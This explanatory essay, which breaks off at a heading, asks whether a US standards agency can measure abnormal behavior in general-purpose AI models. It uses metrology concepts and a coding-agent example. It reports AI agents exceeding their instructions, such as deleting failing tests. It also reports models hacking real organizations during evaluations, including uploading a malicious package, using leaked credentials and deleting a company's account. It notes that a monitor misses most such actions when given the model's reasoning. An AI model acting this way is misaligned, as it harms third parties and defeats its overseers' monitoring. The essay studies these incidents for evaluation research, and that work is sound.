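# Can a standards agency measure abnormal behavior in general-purpose AI models?

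## What the question is, and what metrologists mean by measurement

Section 103 of the US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (S.3312) would have given the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) a new research subject: "methods to detect and understand anomalous behavior of artificial intelligence systems". NIST is the US government's measurement agency. Senator John Thune and seven colleagues from both parties introduced the bill on November 15, 2023. The Senate's commerce committee reported an amended text in December 2024, but that Congress ended a few weeks later without enacting it.

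The clause takes a good deal for granted. Behavior is abnormal if it departs from a stated reference behavior, the baseline, by more than a stated amount. To detect it, a tester has to know the baseline and how far a given system departs from it, and needs some reason to think that another tester would get the same answer. Metrology, the science of measurement, has exacting rules for all of this, which metrologists developed for masses, voltages and concentrations. A general-purpose model is an AI model built for many tasks, such as a large language model. The question is whether measurements of its behavior can satisfy the same rules.

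### The clause and the agency

The committee's amendment replaced the whole text of the bill but kept the clause, with small changes. It changed "detect and understand" to "detect and mitigate" and removed "emergent" from the section's heading. The second half of the clause, on safeguards against "potentially adversarial or compromising anomalous behavior", did not change. Both versions mention detection, but the later one mentions mitigation twice and no longer mentions understanding.

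Neither version of Section 103 defines "anomalous". The bill's long list of definitions applies only to Title II, on accountability, and Section 103 is in Title I, so the drafters in effect left the meaning of the word to NIST. This gives NIST more discretion than it may seem. In the same section, the senators also asked for best practices for detecting AI-generated text, images and other content. A researcher can test such a detector on a thousand pictures, half taken with a camera and half generated by a model, and count its mistakes, because the origin of each picture is known. A test for abnormal behavior can't be checked this way until someone has defined normal behavior.

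NIST is part of the Department of Commerce. It is not a regulator, so it cannot fine a company or keep a product off the market. It describes its mission as promoting innovation and industrial competitiveness by advancing measurement science, standards and technology. It accredits laboratories and provides calibrations, reference data, test methods and reference materials. A reference material is a stable sample with an assigned property value that a laboratory can use to check its own method. NIST also writes guidance, most of it voluntary.

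NIST's work on AI has been mostly guidance. Its *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions* lists the relevant laws and orders. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 directed the agency to support technical standards for trustworthy systems and to develop a framework for managing the risks of AI, which became its AI Risk Management Framework. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 added testbeds. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave NIST a part in building an "AI evaluations ecosystem". Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, has other departments consult NIST's director, among others, on the most advanced models. NIST therefore has reason to work on abnormal behavior even if Congress never revives Section 103.

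The agency could also fulfill such a duty without measuring anything. A document advising companies to monitor their models and investigate surprises would be a method in a loose sense, but companies could all follow it faithfully and still produce results that can't be compared. The norms of metrology begin to matter when someone wants a number that people who didn't produce it can rely on. For example, a hospital might be choosing between two vendors' models, or a government tester might want to know whether this year's model behaves abnormally more often than last year's.

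The part of NIST that tests advanced models has had three names in three years. Two weeks before Thune introduced his bill, the Biden administration announced an institute within NIST in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). The institute would evaluate the most advanced models and help develop standards for their safety, security and testing. On June 3, 2025, the Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gave the center the job of making voluntary agreements with developers, evaluating "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and looking for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" in the systems of foreign adversaries. Of the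 center's official tasks, the last is the closest to the language of Section 103.

The center got its third name after a presidential order of September 29, 2026, announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". By October 12, the date of Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The duties listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* are almost word for word those of 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of November 8, reports that CAISSI has $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, and no permanent leader. Two former officials said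 that the center had begun reporting informally to the White House. It has also stopped publishing its research, which may be the most serious of these problems for a measurement body, because other laboratories cannot repeat unpublished tests.

### The norms, and a kilogram of flour

Metrologists define their terms in two documents from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM): the International Vocabulary of Metrology, or VIM, now cited in its third edition (JCGM 2012), and the Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement, or GUM. The committee wrote the VIM for every field of application and every level of precision, so its scope does not exclude software.

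The vocabulary's first entry defines a "quantity" as a property with "a magnitude that can be expressed as a number and a reference". The reference is often a unit, such as the kilogram, but JCGM also allows a measurement procedure or a reference material. Rockwell hardness, which engineers determine by pressing a point into steel in a prescribed way, is therefore a quantity even though it does not exist apart from that procedure. Properties without a magnitude, such as blood group, are nominal properties, and JCGM (2023) gave them their own chapter in its draft of the fourth edition.

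The remaining terms are easiest to learn from an everyday example. Suppose a baker puts a bowl on a kitchen scale, zeroes the scale, and pours in some flour, and the display reads 1,003 grams.

The *measurand* is the quantity that a measurement is meant to determine, together with the conditions that define it. "The mass of the flour" is an incomplete definition, because ordinary flour is about an eighth water and absorbs more on a humid day. The mass of the flour as it lies in the bowl and the mass of its dry matter are different measurands. For a kilogram of flour, they differ by more than a hundred grams, and a baker can't find out which one the recipe means by using a better scale.

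*Calibration* establishes how an instrument's readings relate to known reference values. The baker borrows a certified one-kilogram weight, puts it on the scale, and again reads 1,003 grams. The scale evidently reads three grams high at this load, so the flour has a mass of 1,000 grams. (In everyday speech, to calibrate a scale is to adjust it until it reads correctly. For metrologists the adjustment is a separate step, and calibration is the finding-out.)

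The weight could also be wrong, so its value needs *traceability*, meaning that it can be traced back to a reference. NIST's *GMP 13 Ensuring Traceability* (2019), quoting the vocabulary, says this requires a "documented unbroken chain of calibrations, each contributing to the measurement uncertainty". In a typical chain described by NIST, an instrument company sends its best reference standard to NIST, which calibrates it and returns it with a report of the result and its uncertainty. The company uses that reference to maintain a working standard, and uses the working standard to calibrate the units it sells. The customer sends the unit back for recalibration after a suitable interval. For the baker's weight, the chain ends at a realization of the kilogram.

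Under this definition, traceability belongs to a result, not to a scale, a laboratory or a brand. According to NIST's guidance, citing a NIST test number is no evidence that a laboratory's measurements are traceable. Every link in the chain also adds some uncertainty, so the baker at the end can never know the mass of the flour better than the company knew the mass of the weight.

*Repeatability* is the agreement between results that the same laboratory gets under the same conditions within a short time. The baker weighs the same bowl ten times in five minutes and sees readings between 1,002 and 1,004 grams. *Reproducibility* is the agreement between results from different laboratories, operators or equipment. A neighbor can test it by weighing the baker's bowl on another scale. Repeatability is much easier to achieve, and people often mistake it for reproducibility, but a badly made scale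 can give the same wrong reading all day. Someone who buys flour from a stranger depends on reproducibility, because the buyer's scale and the seller's scale have to agree.

Finally, *measurement uncertainty* is a stated range of values that someone could reasonably attribute to the measurand. The International Accreditation Service, which accredits laboratories, formally defines it as a non-negative number that describes how widely the values a tester attributes to the measurand are spread, given the information at hand (IAS, 2020). Uncertainty describes how much the baker knows, whereas error is the distance between the result and the true value. The baker cannot know the error, and so cannot correct for it.

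The GUM contains a recipe for working it out. The tester lists every source of doubt and expresses each as a standard deviation. Some of these come from the statistics of repeated readings (the GUM's "Type A") and some from other knowledge, such as a certificate or the resolution of a display ("Type B"). If the sources are independent and bear directly on the result, their squares add:

u = √(u₁² + u₂² + u₃²)

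Suppose the ten readings have a standard deviation of 0.8 grams. Rounding the display to the nearest gram contributes an uncertainty of about 0.3 grams, and the three-gram correction is uncertain by, say, 0.5 grams. The combined uncertainty is then u = √(0.64 + 0.09 + 0.25), or about 1 gram. The tester usually multiplies this by a coverage factor, which IAS (2022) defines as a number larger than one that converts the combined uncertainty into an "expanded" uncertainty. A factor of 2 gives a range that should contain the value about 95 percent of the time, so the baker can report 1,000 grams, plus or minus 2 grams.

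If the bowl sits out overnight in damp weather and the flour's water content rises by one percentage point, the flour gains about ten grams, five times the uncertainty the baker calculated. The scale and the arithmetic are still sound, but the definition of the measurand did not include the time or the humidity. Metrologists call this definitional uncertainty. The GUM's approach assumes that it is negligible beside the other components, as JCGM notes in the introduction to the vocabulary. For flour, adding one line to the definition makes that assumption true. It is much less clear whether any number of added lines would make it true for the behavior of a language model, and much of the disagreement over measuring abnormal behavior is about this question.

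### Why a language model is an unusual object to measure

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T, the "temperature", is a setting the operator chooses. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the top-scoring tokens, and a high one spreads it out. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Two runs from the same prompt may first differ at the fortieth token, and after that the model is continuing two different texts.

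This changes what scatter means. If ten weighings of a bowl of flour disagree, the disagreement comes from the weighing, because the flour has a single mass. But ten runs of a model can disagree even when nothing is wrong with the test, because the model can behave in all ten ways. The probability that the model behaves in a certain way under certain settings could have a single value, which a tester can estimate only by counting over many runs. Randomness alone does not rule out measurement, and metrologists are used to it. No one can predict when a given radioactive atom will decay, yet the activity of a radioactive sample is an accepted quantity with its own unit.

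The inputs are harder to deal with. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of just 100 tokens. Nearly all are gibberish, but there are still far more sensible prompts than anyone could try, and a model that behaves well on one request may behave badly on another that looks much the same. So any measured rate of bad behavior is a rate over a particular collection of tasks that somebody chose. Unlike the mass of the flour, this rate will change if someone chooses a different collection, even if the model stays the same.

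A model is also harder to keep unchanged than a reference mass, which a laboratory can lock in a cabinet. The model stays the same only if someone preserves its weights, the learned numbers that make it up, and runs them the same way each time. Most customers reach the leading models over the internet, where the developer holds the weights and can replace or retrain the model. The developer may also change the standing instructions that precede each user's request, or the tools the model can use. Any of these changes can shift behavior, so a tester who calibrates a method on a model in March may find a different model under the same name in June. That change may be what the tester wants to detect, but then the tester needs something else as a fixed reference.

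### The coding agent

The example from here on is the rate at which a coding agent takes actions outside its instructions. A coding agent is a general-purpose model connected through software to a programmer's tools. The model proposes an action, such as opening a file or running a command, and the software carries it out and returns the result as new text. The model then proposes the next action, and the cycle repeats until the job is done or something stops it.

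Suppose a programmer asks the agent to fix a function that fails a test. Reading the function, editing it and rerunning the test are plainly within the agent's instructions, while deleting the test so that nothing fails is plainly outside them. But the agent might instead upgrade a library that the whole project uses, because the old version contained the fault. Some programmers would be grateful and others would be angry, and the instruction as written doesn't settle whether the upgrade was allowed.

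Leaving aside the doubtful cases, suppose a laboratory gives an agent 200 tasks and the agent takes 40 actions on each. Of these 8,000 actions, 12 fall outside the instructions, and all 12 occur in five tasks. The rate is then 0.15 percent of actions or 2.5 percent of tasks. Both figures are correct, but they belong to different measurands, so a developer who wants to report a low rate could publish the per-action figure.

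A full definition might therefore be the fraction of tasks, drawn from a named collection, on which a named version of the agent, with named settings and tools, takes at least one action that a named rule classes as outside its instructions. The measuring instrument is whatever applies the rule, either a person reading the record of the agent's actions or a second language model, called a judge model. The laboratory would calibrate this instrument by running it on records whose correct classification it already knew. It would check repeatability by running the same tasks through the same agent again. Checking reproducibility would require a second laboratory, with its own reviewers and its own installation of the software. The uncertainty would be a range around 2.5 percent that covered chance variation in the sample and the judge's mistakes. Traceability is harder to establish, because a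 chain of calibrations has to end at a reference standard, and no institute maintains a standard coding agent.

Even with all of that, the laboratory would have measured a rate without establishing that it was abnormal. Five tasks in 200 may be far too many for an agent with access to a bank's payment system, and still a great improvement on the previous version. To call the rate abnormal, someone must add a baseline, perhaps the 1 percent that an earlier version showed on the same tasks, and decide how far from it a rate must be to count as abnormal.

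## The case that abnormal behavior can be measured

The best argument that abnormal behavior can be measured is that measurement agencies have often taken a loosely understood property, such as the hardness or toughness of steel, and turned it into a number by prescribing exactly how to test for it. NIST could try the same approach on the behavior of general-purpose models.

### How a procedure gave hardness a meaning

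A "harder" steel might be one that is more difficult to scratch, dent, cut or bend. In 1919 Stanley P. Rockwell, who worked in a ball-bearing factory, invented a test that measures only resistance to denting, because he wanted a quick way to check the rings that the balls run in. *Rockwell Hardness Measurement of Metallic Materials* (Low, 2001), a NIST guide for users of the test, describes it as the most widely used method for deciding whether to accept metal products.

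Engineers use the Rockwell C scale for hard steels. The machine presses a diamond cone with a rounded tip into the metal with a force of 98 newtons, roughly the weight of 10 kilograms. It holds the force steady for a set time and records the depth of the tip. Next it increases the force at a set rate to 1,471 newtons, holds it again, and returns to 98 newtons. After a last pause, it records the depth a second time. The hardness number depends only on the difference between the two depths, h, in millimeters:

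HRC = 100 − h / 0.002

If the tip is 0.08 millimeters deeper at the second reading, the steel has a hardness of 60 HRC. The constants that convert depth to hardness are arbitrary. The result also depends on timing, because metal creeps under a load and springs back afterwards, so a longer pause gives a different number for the same piece of steel. Low therefore considers a result incomplete unless the user also knows the sequence of forces and pauses that produced it.

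In *Rockwell Hardness*, Low, Gettings and colleagues (1999) wrote that Rockwell hardness is "not a fundamental physical property of a material", and no other kind of instrument can measure it independently. A quantity like this is called a method-defined measurand.

A Rockwell machine is wrong if its readings differ from those of NIST's reference machine, which defines the US scale using a particular diamond and sequence of forces and pauses. In 1998 NIST began selling steel blocks that it had tested on this machine, with hardnesses of about 25, 45 and 63 HRC. Commercial laboratories use these blocks to calibrate their own machines, then produce more blocks for factories.

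A factory can check its hardness-testing machine directly, by measuring the forces it applies and the accuracy of its depth gauge, or indirectly, by testing a block of certified hardness. In the indirect check, the operator typically makes five dents in the block and compares the average reading with the certified value. If the certified value is 45.0 HRC and the readings average 45.6, the machine reads 0.6 points high and passes under a one-point tolerance.

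Tolerance differs from uncertainty, although both often appear after a plus-or-minus sign. In Low's example, a laboratory certifies a block at 25.3 HRC with an uncertainty of 0.4, which describes how well the laboratory knows the block's hardness. A tolerance of 1.0 on the same block describes how far a user's machine may deviate before it fails. Laboratories work out uncertainties from evidence, but a committee has to choose a tolerance. The "stated amount" in the definition of abnormal behavior is a tolerance, so it also has to be chosen.

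A reading of 60 HRC therefore means a diamond sank to a certain depth under certain conditions. It does not measure how long a bearing will last. Even a machine that passes the indirect check may be faulty. Low reports that some equipment makers believed most Rockwell machines in the United States would fail a full direct check, because technicians had compensated for one fault by misadjusting another part. Such a machine gives correct readings on the blocks but may give wrong ones on other metals.

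International agreement also took a long time. NIST's 1998 scale differed from the one American industry had been using, especially for the hardest steels. A comparison among national institutes in 1999, eighty years after Rockwell's invention, still found significant differences. Manufacturers found the test useful throughout, which suggests that a standard for AI could also be useful before every laboratory agrees.

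### The same approach for a coding agent

A standards committee could define "the rate of out-of-scope actions under protocol P" in much the same way. Protocol P would specify the tasks, settings, tools and rule from the coding-agent example, the time allowed for each task, and the judge model that applies the rule. Testers would count the tasks with at least one out-of-scope action, not the individual actions. A laboratory that followed P and found out-of-scope actions in five of the 200 tasks would report a precisely defined rate of 2.5 percent.

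The protocol can also specify how to classify doubtful cases such as the library upgrade. P might allow the upgrade if it repairs the fault, while a stricter protocol Q might forbid any change to software that the programmer did not mention. If the agent made such upgrades in seven further tasks, its rate would be 2.5 percent under P and 6 percent under Q. The two results are compatible, just as a steel's readings on two Rockwell scales are. The American standard has thirty of those scales, each with its own combination of tip and forces, and engineers write the scale's symbol after the number to prevent confusion.

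Instead of steel blocks, the committee could supply records of agents at work that a panel of programmers had already classified. A laboratory would run its judge model on these records, which would be a kind of reference material for AI, and would have to correct the judge if it made more mistakes than the tolerance allowed. The records could fail in the same way as the blocks, since a developer might tune a judge until it did well on them and poorly on everything else. The laboratory would also have to state an uncertainty, which NIST has begun to address for AI evaluations in its report AI 800-3.

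A buyer could use a rate to define abnormality by writing into a contract that a new version must score no more than one percentage point above the old one under P. An engineer does something similar when a drawing calls for steel with a hardness between 58 and 62 HRC. Setting those limits takes judgment, but an inspector can then measure whether a piece of steel falls within them.

The committee replaces the word "abnormal" with a procedure, which answers the complaint that the word is too vague to measure. Anyone who dislikes the procedure can propose another.

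### The people who want to measure

In *Metrology for AI* (2019), the Google researchers Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo applied these ideas to AI before large language models were widely used. They treated a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, as a measuring instrument, and argued that users should know its precision and the smallest difference it can detect. Their example was WS353, a list of 353 word pairs, each rated for similarity from 0 to 10 by 13 to 16 people. Researchers scored a program by how well its ranking of the pairs matched the average human ranking.

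Four published programs scored from 0.74 to 0.84 on this test. When Welty and colleagues compared each program with the individual raters instead of their average, the scores varied so much from rater to rater that no two programs differed significantly. They also collected new ratings from different people, and the rated similarity of "Arafat" and "peace" fell from 6.73 to 1.19, probably because the news had changed since the first ratings.

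The comparison of the four programs is less damning than it looks. The test treated the programs' scores as if they came from separate groups of raters, but the same raters had judged them all, and a rater-by-rater comparison might well have found a difference. The programs also kept the same order when Welty and colleagues scored them against two new sets of ratings. Welty and colleagues' main point still holds, because this argument about the instrument depends on having the individual ratings and a second set of raters. *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (2024), a later paper, goes further and calls for a separate discipline of "model metrology" that would work out good practice in advance instead of finding faults in benchmarks after people have come to rely on them.

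National laboratories have started this work. Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL), which maintains the country's measurement standards, opened a Centre for AI Measurement on November 10, 2026. According to NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*, the centre will help make tests of AI systems easier to repeat and compare, partly by working out how to define the quantity being measured and state the uncertainty. In the United States, NIST wrote in September 2025 that its center and the British AI Security Institute were working towards "best practices in metrology and standards development for AI models".

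However, NIST's newest proposal, the draft TEVV-Athlon framework of August 2026, doesn't fit the Rockwell pattern very well. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), organizations would follow four stages to build their own assessments, tied to the concepts they want to measure, rather than use "one-size-fits-all tests". That may suit a hospital that wants to know whether a model works on its own wards. But if every hospital writes its own protocol, hospitals won't be able to compare their results, even though each result is well defined.

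Stanford University's AI Measurement Science group ran *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition* from September to November 2026 to study whether test results can predict anything. Entrants wrote programs to forecast whether a given AI system had answered a given question correctly, using questions that were not in the released training data. The organizers scored each forecast by the square of its distance from the outcome, which was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores were better, and a program that always answered 0.5 would score 0.25. The organizers defined the system under test strictly, including the model, its effort setting and the version of the harness (the software that runs the model), so that "the same model run under two harnesses is two subjects".

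OpenAI wants measurements for use in regulation. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, writes that governments "should develop common ways to measure this progress", referring to AI that speeds up the development of more AI. He also wants developers to be required to monitor models for pursuing goals in ways that "violate human intent or established boundaries", which would cover a coding agent that exceeds its instructions. This is good evidence of demand for a common measurement, but it doesn't show that one is possible. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's policy framework, objects that the framework "relies on measurement and definitions that do not exist" and leaves CAISI to develop them.

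Jake Taylor, who helped set up NIST's AI safety work in 2023 and now runs Axiomatic AI, has a more detailed plan. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) compares AI with chip making, where measuring a silicon wafer after each production step shows which step went wrong, and testing it only at the end shows just that it failed. Taylor wants evaluators to work alongside developers and test at each step, and wants NIST's center to publish some of its tests. Federal agencies could then require sellers to state "which constraints were checked, by what method, and within what uncertainty bounds". He points out that NIST has validated cryptographic products since 1995, and that this created a market for trustworthy ones.

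Taylor also expects the objection that published tests would show an adversary what to evade. He replies that the ciphers protecting federal systems are public and that people trust them for that reason. The comparison is not quite fair, because a good cipher stays secure when everyone knows how it works, but a developer can train a model on a published test until the score no longer means much. The Rockwell hardness test doesn't have this weakness, since a steel maker can't make a bearing that resists only the test's diamond tip.

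### Precise measurements of the wrong thing

Protocol P could produce precise, reproducible results without measuring how agents behave in real work. Its 200 tasks might be too tidy to elicit the shortcuts an agent takes in a real company's code. Phrenologists could likewise measure the bumps on a skull precisely and reproduce each other's results without learning anything about the owner's character. Psychologists call this a problem of construct validity, and Welty and colleagues acknowledge that metrology has no definition of validity.

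Defenders of method-defined measurands can reply that a procedure is shown to be useful when its results correlate with performance in service. Low notes that hardness, for example, correlates with strength and resistance to wear. The Charpy impact test, which measures the energy needed to break a piece of metal with a sudden blow, is a more dramatic example.

In the Charpy test, as NIST describes it, an operator places a small notched bar at the bottom of a pendulum's swing and releases the pendulum from a known height. The pendulum breaks the bar and swings up the other side, but not as high as it started, and the difference in height gives the energy absorbed by the break. As with hardness, the number depends on the procedure. NIST sends out sets of reference bars, and a user's machine passes if its result is within 1.4 joules or 5 percent of the average from NIST's three master machines.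 *Charpy Verification Program* (McCowan, Siewert and Vigliotti, 2003) acknowledges that "by our own definition the average value of the three machines is correct."

Engineers had argued since the early 1900s about whether the Charpy impact test would ever be reproducible enough to serve as a standard. Between 1942 and 1946, many of America's wartime Liberty cargo ships suffered fractures. According to Fastener and Fixing's *The history of the impact test* (2022), investigators found a relationship in the impact results that tensile tests, chemical analysis and the steel's microstructure had not revealed. They set a minimum Charpy value of 15 foot-pounds, or about 20 joules. Engineers could then defend the Charpy number without claiming it captured everything people mean by toughness.

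For protocol P to earn the same standing, someone would have to compare agents' scores with their later conduct at work. Stanford's competition predicts answers to benchmark questions, not accidents, so it doesn't make this comparison. The comparison would take a great deal of data. Suppose one version of an agent destroys a customer's files once in every 10,000 tasks, and another once in every 5,000. Over 100,000 tasks each, the expected counts are 10 and 20. Chance moves these counts by about 3 and 4.5, the square roots of the expected numbers, so the difference of 10 has a standard deviation of about 5.5. Even 100,000 tasks per version would barely separate the two, and a researcher would need many versions to establish a correlation. Customers might also give riskier work to the agents with the best scores, which would hide the relationship even if P were a good test.

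Someone would also have to notice the accidents. Taylor recalls that in the summer of 2026 a system using OpenAI's models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing the system's hacking ability. Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion five days before OpenAI connected it to the test. OpenAI is developing a framework for reporting serious incidents, according to Lehane, and wants a legal duty to notify affected companies. Researchers could count accidents from such reports, but they would still need to know how many tasks the agents had carried out without one.

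A correlation might not last, either. Low warns that there is no general way to convert a Rockwell number into a tensile strength, and advises engineers to avoid even approximate conversions unless comparison tests support them. A metallurgist who has done those tests can keep using the result as long as mills make the same steel. Taylor puts the release cycle of leading AI models at six months, so by the time researchers had linked protocol P to accidents, customers might have moved on to other models. The link could still hold for the new models. A laboratory could test this by forecasting each new version's accident rate from its score under P, publishing the forecast, and checking it a year later.

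## The case that abnormality is a judgment and not a quantity

The committee that writes protocol P has to decide whether a coding agent may upgrade a library that nobody mentioned. Once it has decided, anyone can count the upgrades. Skeptics argue that the decision itself makes an upgrade abnormal, and that writing it into a procedure does not turn it into a measurement. Their arguments draw on the vocabulary of metrology, the social sciences and mathematical logic, and each needs a separate reply.

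### A label has no size

JCGM states in a note to its definition of measurement, "Measurement does not apply to nominal properties." "Abnormal" seems to be a nominal property, like blood group. An action either falls outside the agent's instructions or it doesn't, and a tester can't average two labels or give one a standard deviation. The GUM's method for calculating uncertainty requires numbers that can be squared and added. By JCGM's definition, then, a detector that outputs only the word "abnormal" is not making a measurement.

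In the next note of the same entry, JCGM accepts "counting of entities", which offers the start of a reply. A blood bank can't measure a donor's blood group, but it can count the donors in group O, and their share, 45 percent, is a quantity. The coding agent's 2.5 percent is a quantity too. This support is thinner than it looks, though. BIPM's *Concepts of continuous quantities & countable aggregates and nomenclature*, a presentation from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures, uses the words "Not a lot!" to sum up what the vocabulary and the official brochure on units contain about counting.

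Uncertainty about the labels also makes the count uncertain. Laboratories know how to state such uncertainty. Antonio Possolo's *Simple Guide for Evaluating and Expressing the Uncertainty of NIST Measurement Results* (2015) allows the property being measured to be qualitative and describes uncertainty as a probability distribution over its possible values. In one of its examples, a forensic examiner uses the refractive index and chemical composition of a glass fragment to work out what kind of glass it is, and can give a probability for each kind.

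A laboratory could do the same for the coding agent. Suppose that five of the 200 tasks plainly contain an out-of-scope action, and that reviewers think each of seven library upgrades has an even chance of being out of scope. The expected count is 5 + 7 × 0.5, or 8.5 tasks. All seven upgrades depend on the same question, whether an instruction to fix a fault permits an upgrade, so the true count is either 5 or 12 and the standard deviation is 3.5 tasks. If the seven doubts were independent, the standard deviation would be √(7 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 1.3 tasks, and running 2,000 tasks instead of 200 would reduce it from about 0.7% of all tasks to 0.2%. Because the doubt is shared, the standard deviation would stay at 1.75% of all tasks however many the laboratory ran.

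The glass case also differs from the upgrade case because the fragment came from either a window or a headlamp, even if the examiner never finds out which. If the programmer never thought about upgrades, there may be no fact about whether the instruction allowed one, and a probability of one half would then refer to a rule that nobody has made yet.

Metrologists have also disagreed about whether "measurement" should extend to nominal properties. JCGM put the question to its member organizations while drafting the fourth edition of its vocabulary, and received strong opinions on both sides. The 2023 draft reserves "measurement" for quantities but widens "metrology" to include classifying nominal properties, because most national institutes already do this work. One commenter objected that chemists and biologists have long spoken of qualitative measurement, and JCGM replied that the scope of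 the word was "a strategic question".

In the 2023 draft, a property also counts as a quantity if people can rank instances of it, even if it has no unit, like the hardness of minerals on the Mohs scale. If reviewers agree that destroying a customer's files is worse than deleting a test, and that deleting a test is worse than an unrequested upgrade, then severity is a quantity. NIST could therefore rank or classify behavior and still be doing metrology. The vocabulary is a poor reason for NIST not to try. A better reason is that the rule about upgrades is undecided, and the social scientists begin their argument with that problem.

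### A word with several meanings

Wallach, Jacobs and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, adapt a scheme that political scientists developed for measuring concepts such as democracy. One scholar may call a country democratic because it holds contested elections, while another also requires a free press. Their indexes can rank the same countries differently even if both scholars count correctly.

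The scheme has four levels. The background concept, at the top, is the whole range of meanings people attach to a word. Researchers systematize it by choosing one meaning and stating it explicitly. They then build an instrument, such as a set of tasks with scoring rules, and apply it to get the measurements. Wallach and colleagues complain that AI researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument.

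Skipping a level would cause serious problems with "abnormal", because the word can mean unusual, unintended, unauthorized or harmful. If an agent suddenly starts finding faults its predecessors missed, its behavior is unusual, but nobody wants it stopped. Deleting a failing test is bad behavior, but it is usual for an agent that does it in half of its tasks.

Separating the levels also helps people see what they disagree about. A critic who finds protocol P's rate too low may mean that P should forbid library upgrades, or that P's judge model overlooked some forbidden actions. More data can settle only the complaint about the judge. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) similarly warns that evaluators who confuse a criterion with the metric that scores it can no longer ask whether the metric was appropriate.

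Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading machine learning and language processing conferences for construct validity, meaning evidence that a test measures what its makers say it does. About half of the benchmarks set out to measure an abstract idea, such as reasoning or harmlessness, without a clear or settled definition of it. Only 16 percent used statistical methods to compare models. Some also mixed abilities together. For example, if a logic puzzle requires its answer in an awkward format, a model that solves the puzzle but gets the format wrong receives a low score for logic.

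The reviewers had to judge whether each definition was clear, so the figure of one half is less certain than the 16 percent. The benchmarks also came from conference papers, and researchers who write those have more to gain from a new test than from a year spent negotiating its terms. Negotiating terms is a standards committee's job. Wallach and colleagues want evaluators to keep measuring but to do it better, and a committee will have done what they ask if it writes down which sense of "abnormal" it means before anyone scores a model.

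Different users need different senses of "abnormal", so one number can't serve them all. Engineers accept thirty Rockwell hardness scales because choosing among them doesn't assign blame. But a developer whose model has broken into someone else's computer has a strong interest in what people call that behavior.

### What "misaligned" depended on

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organizations during tests of their hacking ability. Each test was a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model attacks a fictional target to find a hidden piece of text. The prompts stated that there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure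 than a model alignment failure". The models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that everything they met was part of a simulation.

In September Anthropic published a much longer assessment, which added a fourth incident and called the behavior misaligned. The records of the first three incidents had not changed, but Anthropic had changed its mind about what the models believed. It wrote that it should not have relied solely on their stated beliefs.

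In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that most Python software comes from. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model generally described the internet as simulated. To find out whether this was an honest mistake, Anthropic's researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence out of context. The copies judged 79 percent of it to be a sign of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labeled incoming evidence as a sign of a real system in only about 1 percent of its actions.

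The researchers also replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, adding signs that the internet was real. With these signs, the model noted that its target might be real in 88 percent of replays, up from about 11 percent, but it went ahead about 45 percent of the time with or without them. It gave up the original route only when a line of text explicitly stated that the host was live on the public internet. Anthropic concluded that the model had reasoned with a bias towards continuing and had acted recklessly.

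Claude Opus 4.7 also attacked a real company, downloaded its users' email addresses and deleted an account. This model recognized that the company was real but assumed the organizers had included it in the exercise. Adding a notice that access was not permitted cut the share of replays in which the model acted against the company from about 69 percent to 23 percent. Anthropic rated this case less worrying than Mythos 5's, in a table it describes as "a subjective assessment".

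Both models broke into a company that never agreed to take part, and Opus 4.7 arguably did more direct damage. The ratings differ because Anthropic attributed different beliefs to the two models. Its experiments produced many numbers, but none of them measures how misaligned a model is. To rate a model from those numbers, someone has to decide what it means for a model to believe something and how much care a well-behaved model would have taken. Anthropic reports that its own researchers sometimes disagreed about such questions.

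The model's account of its beliefs also affected the monitoring results. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, a language model that reads records of other models' work, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the actions when the record included the model's reasoning, and about half when the reasoning was removed. A protocol would therefore have to specify whether the judge model sees the agent's reasoning, which is a separate issue from how often the judge makes mistakes.

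### A definition that leaves out belief

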